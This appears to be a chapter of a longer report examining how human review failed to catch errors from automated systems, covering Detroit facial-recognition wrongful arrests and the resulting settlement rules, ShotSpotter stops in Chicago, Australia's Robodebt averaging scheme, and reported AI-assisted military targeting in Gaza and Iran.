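In October 2018 a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. A detective later asked for a face search of three stills from the shop's video, and the Michigan State Police ran it. *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (2023), which Williams's lawyers commissioned, gives the most detailed account.

The state police searched about 49 million photographs with two programs, each of which returned 243 candidates. One program ranked a photograph from Williams's expired driving licence ninth. His current licence photograph was also in the database, but neither program returned it. A search of an FBI system with the same still returned no candidates.

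Up to 242 of the 243 candidates would have been the wrong person even if the thief had been among them. An analyst chose Williams by eye and recorded the quality of the still as "poor". The Michigan State Police's *Investigative Lead Report Supplemental Information* (2024) lists the forehead and eyebrows as hidden by the hat. It lists the neck as not visible, though the eyes, nose and mouth appeared consistent. King estimates that the face had 17 to 20 pixels between the eyes. Software vendors had told him that false matches become much more likely below 35. A supervisor, who received only the still and the licence photograph, approved the match within four minutes.

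The report sent to Detroit carried a warning in capital letters that it was not a positive identification or probable cause for an arrest. Detroit police then showed six photographs to a security contractor who had seen the thief only in the same video, and she picked Williams. A prosecutor authorised a warrant in August 2019, and officers arrested Williams the following January outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters. He spent about 30 hours in jail. When the detective returned from leave and watched the interrogation video, he concluded that Williams was not the thief.

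Several people had known of reasons to doubt the match. The table draws on King's report, the Detroit police's *Facial Recognition Technology Policy Review* (2024) and the *First Amended Complaint* (2023) that the American Civil Liberties Union and other lawyers filed for Williams.

| Reason for doubt | Who knew before the arrest | Did the warrant request disclose it? |
|---|---|---|
| The still was poor and much of the face was hidden | State police analyst | No, according to the complaint |
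| The software matched an expired licence but not the current one | State police | No, according to the complaint |
| The witness had seen only the video | Detroit detective | No, as the police review confirms |
| The witness had heard that face recognition produced the lead | Detroit police, according to the complaint | No, according to the complaint |
| A number plate from thefts the detective thought were related had no link to Williams | Detroit police, according to the complaint | No, according to the complaint |

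The city paid Williams $300,000 to settle without admitting liability, as White reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (2024), so no trial tested the complaint's allegations. But the police review confirms the most damaging omission, which was that the request left out the fact that the only witness had never seen the thief. A prosecutor who knew this would have had little evidence left except a resemblance between two photographs. Including it would probably have prevented the arrest, provided that the prosecutor read the request.

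The warning in capital letters did not prevent Williams's arrest. It applied to every match the state police sent out, so it gave the detective no particular reason to doubt this one. The detective could have asked about the mismatch with the current licence, which was specific to Williams, and about where Williams was at the time of the theft. According to the complaint, Williams was driving home from work outside Detroit.

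### A second arrest under stricter rules

Detroit had no policy on face recognition when the detective requested the search. It issued one in September 2019, and the police review concludes that this policy would have prevented Williams's arrest. That is probably right, but only because the policy limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions, and the theft at Shinola was neither.

Porcha Woodruff's case was a better test because she was suspected of carjacking. Detroit police arrested her in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant. She spent ten hours in jail, according to Michigan Public (2025). By then, a trained examiner and a supervisor had to confirm each facial recognition match, and under police policy a match already did not count as a positive identification.

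According to the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), which supported Woodruff, the detective used a face match and the victim's choice from a photo line-up to apply for a warrant to arrest her. But Woodruff was in the line-up because she resembled the person on the video, and officers had chosen the other five photographs by hand, so the victim's choice added little evidence. The detective realised the mistake as soon as she saw Woodruff in custody.

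Woodruff sued the detective and lost in August 2025, when the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan issued its *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). Judge Judith Levy called the arrest troubling but found that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown a lack of probable cause. The detective did not immediately know of evidence that would have cleared Woodruff. Woodruff's lawyer replied that investigators should have investigated further, and said he would appeal, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

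When courts judge officers by what they knew at the time, officers have little reason to find out more before they apply for a warrant. If the law permits an arrest based on a match and a line-up, a stricter requirement has to come from elsewhere, such as a police department's own rules.

### What Detroit has required since 2024

Williams's settlement supplied such rules. They appear in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), which the court can enforce until June 2028:

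- Police may search only still images, and only when investigating a violent crime or a first-degree home invasion.
- An examiner must describe the image's quality and reject an unsuitable one. A second examiner and a supervisor must agree with any match.
- A report on the match must accompany every warrant request for the person it names. It must show the original image and any edits, list whatever makes the result less reliable, and give the dates of the person's other photographs in the database.
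- Before a photo line-up, a supervisor must confirm that reliable evidence besides the match connects the person to the crime. The witness must have seen the offender in person and must record how confident they are in their choice. The officer showing the photographs must not know which one is the suspect.
- Police may not arrest someone on a match and a line-up alone. They need further independent evidence.
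- Two commanding officers must approve in writing before an arrest or a warrant request.

These rules are the closest real equivalent to the form at the invented stadium. The form for commanders has boxes for "approved" and "denied", and another section lists the further evidence, such as DNA, fingerprints or phone records. As written, the rules would have stopped both arrests, because Woodruff's case lacked the further evidence and the witness in Williams's line-up had never seen the thief. The list of photograph dates would also have prompted someone to ask why the software had missed Williams's newer picture.

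The report must describe what could make the match wrong, but nobody has to estimate how likely an error is. This may be sensible, because no one could have calculated a reliable probability for a face as blurred as the one in the Shinola video, and an invented figure might have been more persuasive than a plain description of the hat and the shadows.

The settlement also required training and an audit of arrests and warrants since February 2017 that followed a facial recognition match. Police had to notify the prosecutor of any arrest the audit found to be based only on a match, or only on a match and a line-up. ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* attributes every wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a facial recognition match to line-ups based solely on such matches.

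Detroit's searches fell to nine in 2025, so few that the absence of a new wrongful arrest would prove little. Suppose one search in 100 led to a wrongful arrest under the old rules. Even if the new rules did nothing, there would be a 91% chance that nine searches produced none. Police must report the number of searches and leads to a civilian board every week, but they do not have to publish how many arrests the commanders refused, which would be the most direct sign of whether the approval step matters.

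### Face-match arrests in 2025 and 2026

By May 2023, King had counted five documented wrongful arrests in the United States that followed face matches, all of Black men. Detroit police jailed one of the men, Michael Oliver, for more than two days in 2019 over a stolen phone, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit*. More cases have emerged since.

New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 after a woman reported that a delivery man had exposed himself to her. Software had matched Williams to a grainy still, and the woman then chose him from a photo line-up. The New York Times found that he was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described, and that phone data placed him miles away. He spent more than two days in jail, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

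In July 2025, officers arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. According to local news reports from March 2026, after a face match, a detective had compared the suspect with Lipps's driving licence and social media photographs and thought that her features, build and hair fitted. She spent more than five months in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges after her lawyer produced bank records showing that she had been in Tennessee.

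British police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, in January 2026 over a burglary in Milton Keynes. The Guardian reported that Thames Valley Police defended the arrest by saying officers had made their own visual assessment after the software's match.

Someone checked the match in each of these cases, but only by looking at the face again. Phone and bank records, which do not depend on resemblance, could have cleared Trevis Williams and Lipps before their arrests if detectives had been required to look for those records first.

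Nobody knows how many similar cases there are. The ACLU brief cites a 2024 Washington Post investigation of more than 1,000 criminal cases in which police used face recognition. Authorities routinely failed to tell defendants that police had used it. Someone who pleads guilty or is released without learning of the match will never appear on a list of wrongful face-match arrests.

### Gunshot alerts in Chicago

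A gunshot detector estimates where a suspected shot was fired but does not identify the shooter. Its microphones pick up a bang, software and the company's staff classify it, and police go to the estimated location. Anyone they find there may be the shooter, a victim or an uninvolved neighbour.

Chicago used ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system, until September 2024. In a 2021 report, the city's inspector general examined about 50,000 alerts and found that police had recorded evidence of a gun crime after roughly 9% of them. Some of the other alerts may also have been responses to real gunfire, since a shooter can leave no evidence. But an alert did not give arriving officers good reason to assume that a particular person nearby had fired a gun. The inspector general also found that some officers justified stops partly by how often alerts occurred in the area.

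In August 2025 the city settled a lawsuit over such stops. One plaintiff had spent almost a year in jail on a murder charge based partly on an alert before prosecutors dropped the charge for lack of evidence. Under the settlement, police may not stop someone merely because they are near the location of an alert. Officers need other facts that point to that person, such as a witness's description.

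Chicago had already switched the system off, so the rule matters mainly if the city buys another one. The rule requires evidence for a stop but not a supervisor's prior approval, which is understandable when a gunman may be a few yards away. As a result, officers will usually explain a stop only afterwards, and a vague description of "suspicious behaviour" could formally satisfy the rule.

During a stop, the officer decides what to do and can refuse to act. Telling officers the system's record beforehand might help them, but knowing that only one alert in 11 leads to recorded evidence of a gun crime could also make them less careful when approaching a real shooting.

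### Robodebt and an unlawful rule

Better evidence about one person could have prevented the mistake in each of the Detroit and Chicago cases, but Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on a faulty rule. The government used the scheme between 2015 and 2019 to claim money back from people who had received benefits. A Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes reported in July 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

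Australian benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office held annual income figures. If someone did not supply payslips, the scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

An invented example shows the error. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly claims $500 a fortnight for the other half. Suppose that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100. Her annual income is $26,000, so the average is $1,000 a fortnight. The system calculates that her benefit should have fallen by

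($1,000 − $100) × 0.5 = $450 a fortnight

Over 13 fortnights, that adds up to a debt of $5,850. She owes nothing, because she had no earnings in any of the fortnights when she claimed. She has to disprove the debt herself, perhaps with payslips from an employer that closed years ago.

The Commission found that officials knew of the legal problem before the scheme began. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging did not fit the law. A briefing in early 2015 told the minister, Scott Morrison, that the change would need legislation, but the proposal that went to cabinet said it would not. The Commission found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejected.

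Someone had therefore stated the uncertainty in writing, but the people with authority to approve the scheme never saw it. Hill calls this kind of loss qualification attrition, although the Commission did not treat it as innocent. If cabinet had seen the lawyers' advice itself, ministers would probably have had to change the law or drop averaging, but an official's summary of the advice would not have been enough.

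Requiring a form for each debt might have helped. If the form had asked for proof of income in the relevant fortnight, an honest official would often have written "none", and a careful one could have refused to proceed. But the department's policy treated the annual figure as sufficient, so staff could have entered "tax office data" on every form and attached the correct figure. The forms would have been complete and accurate even when the debts were unlawful.

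From 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal these decisions to the tribunal's next level, where a ruling would have been public. It cancelled or recalculated those debts but continued to use averaging on other people. In November 2019 it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was not valid. A judge later put the unlawful claims at about A$1.76 billion against some 433,000 people.

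Individual review can correct an unlawful policy only if a reviewer's refusal in one case affects later cases. A rule could, for example, require an agency to suspend a scheme after several reviewers reject decisions for the same reason. Robodebt's managers faced no such rule, but Deng's design for fraud checks includes a similar one, under which the software loses permission to act alone when its estimated error rate becomes too high.

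### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known account of AI in wartime targeting is Yuval Abraham's April 2024 report in +972 Magazine and Local Call that Israel had used a system called Lavender to identify suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. His sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the war in Gaza, and the Israeli army disputes his account.

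According to these officers, Lavender gave people in Gaza a score based on surveillance data and at one point marked up to 37,000 as suspected militants. Staff checked a random sample of several hundred and found the system was right about 90% of the time. The army then allowed officers to use Lavender's lists without examining why the system chose each person. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male.

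The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal requirements. This account conflicts with the officers' account of what the system did and how much checking took place. A written directive requiring verification would not settle how much checking took place, because the officers claim that people did not do the required checks.

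If the officers' figures are right, an error rate of 10% across the whole list would mean 3,700 people were wrongly marked, though the army did not attack everyone on it. Checking 37,000 names at twenty seconds each would take one person about 206 hours, or roughly five weeks of work. Checking for a man's voice or face could reveal that the system had picked a woman by mistake, but not that a man was a civilian.

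According to this account, commanders knew the estimated error rate and accepted it, so writing "one in ten" on each approval would probably have changed little. Evidence about the particular man might have changed a decision, if there had been time to examine it and the commander had been willing to accept fewer strikes.

*Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) argues that Lavender could in principle have passed the formal legal review that new weapons need. It attributes the problem mainly to how armed forces use such systems to produce many targets quickly. This is a military example of approving a system once and then paying too little attention to the decisions that follow. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) includes Lavender among six government systems from different countries and says that weak compliance by users can nullify human oversight.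 It acknowledges that public information about such systems is incomplete.

### Targeting in the 2026 Iran war

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed that American forces were using AI tools in the campaign to sort through large amounts of data. He said that humans would always make the final decisions about what to shoot and when. He did not say which targets the tools suggested or how long anyone spent checking those targets.

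Press reports added that the main system was Maven and that it used Anthropic's language model Claude to help suggest and rank targets. These details came largely from unnamed people familiar with the work.

Much of the public concern was about a strike that hit a girls' primary school in the southern city of Minab on the first day. Iranian officials said it killed more than 160 people. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary American military inquiry had found the United States responsible. The school building had once been part of a neighbouring naval base, and officers had apparently used out-of-date information to prepare the target. Officials told the newspaper that human error was a more likely cause than AI.

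That evidence does not confirm that the Minab strike was an AI mistake. Software may still have contributed, because a system that ranks targets from an old database can pass on an old error faster. The public reports do not identify who approved the strike or what that person saw.

Recording the date when someone last checked the building's use might have prompted a fresh check, and satellite images from recent years showed a wall between the school and the base. A confidence score would have been little use if it was based on the same outdated information. Wu and colleagues' rule that expired evidence does not count would have blocked the strike until someone checked again, but only if the database had recorded the age of the information correctly.

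### What a collection of failures leaves out

These cases came to light because something went badly wrong, so they are a poor sample. Suppose a police force uses a form for 1,000 proposed arrests, 50 of them wrongful, and the form stops 40 of those 50. Ten innocent people still go to jail, and journalists may find a signed form in each of their files. Someone who read only those ten reports would conclude that the form was useless, even though it prevented four-fifths of the wrongful arrests.

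Case reports can also make a missing disclosure look more important than it was. The request for a warrant to arrest Williams left out facts that might have prevented his arrest. Other requests may have left out just as much and still led to the right person, but nobody sues over those. Testing whether disclosure matters would require comparing requests with and without it, including those that led to correct arrests.

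Hindsight also affects judgements about what would have changed the result. The expired licence looks like an obvious clue now that Williams is known to be innocent, but a busy prosecutor in 2019 might have seen it as a technical detail. The judgement is still more secure in his case than in most, because disclosing the omitted fact about the witness would have removed nearly all the remaining evidence. For Lavender and Minab, the judgement depends on records that the armed forces have not published.

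Some of the missing evidence would be easy to collect. Detroit's commanders already have to tick a box on a form when they deny an arrest. If the department published the number of denials and later checked whether someone else had committed the crime, outsiders could begin to count the mistakes the form prevents.
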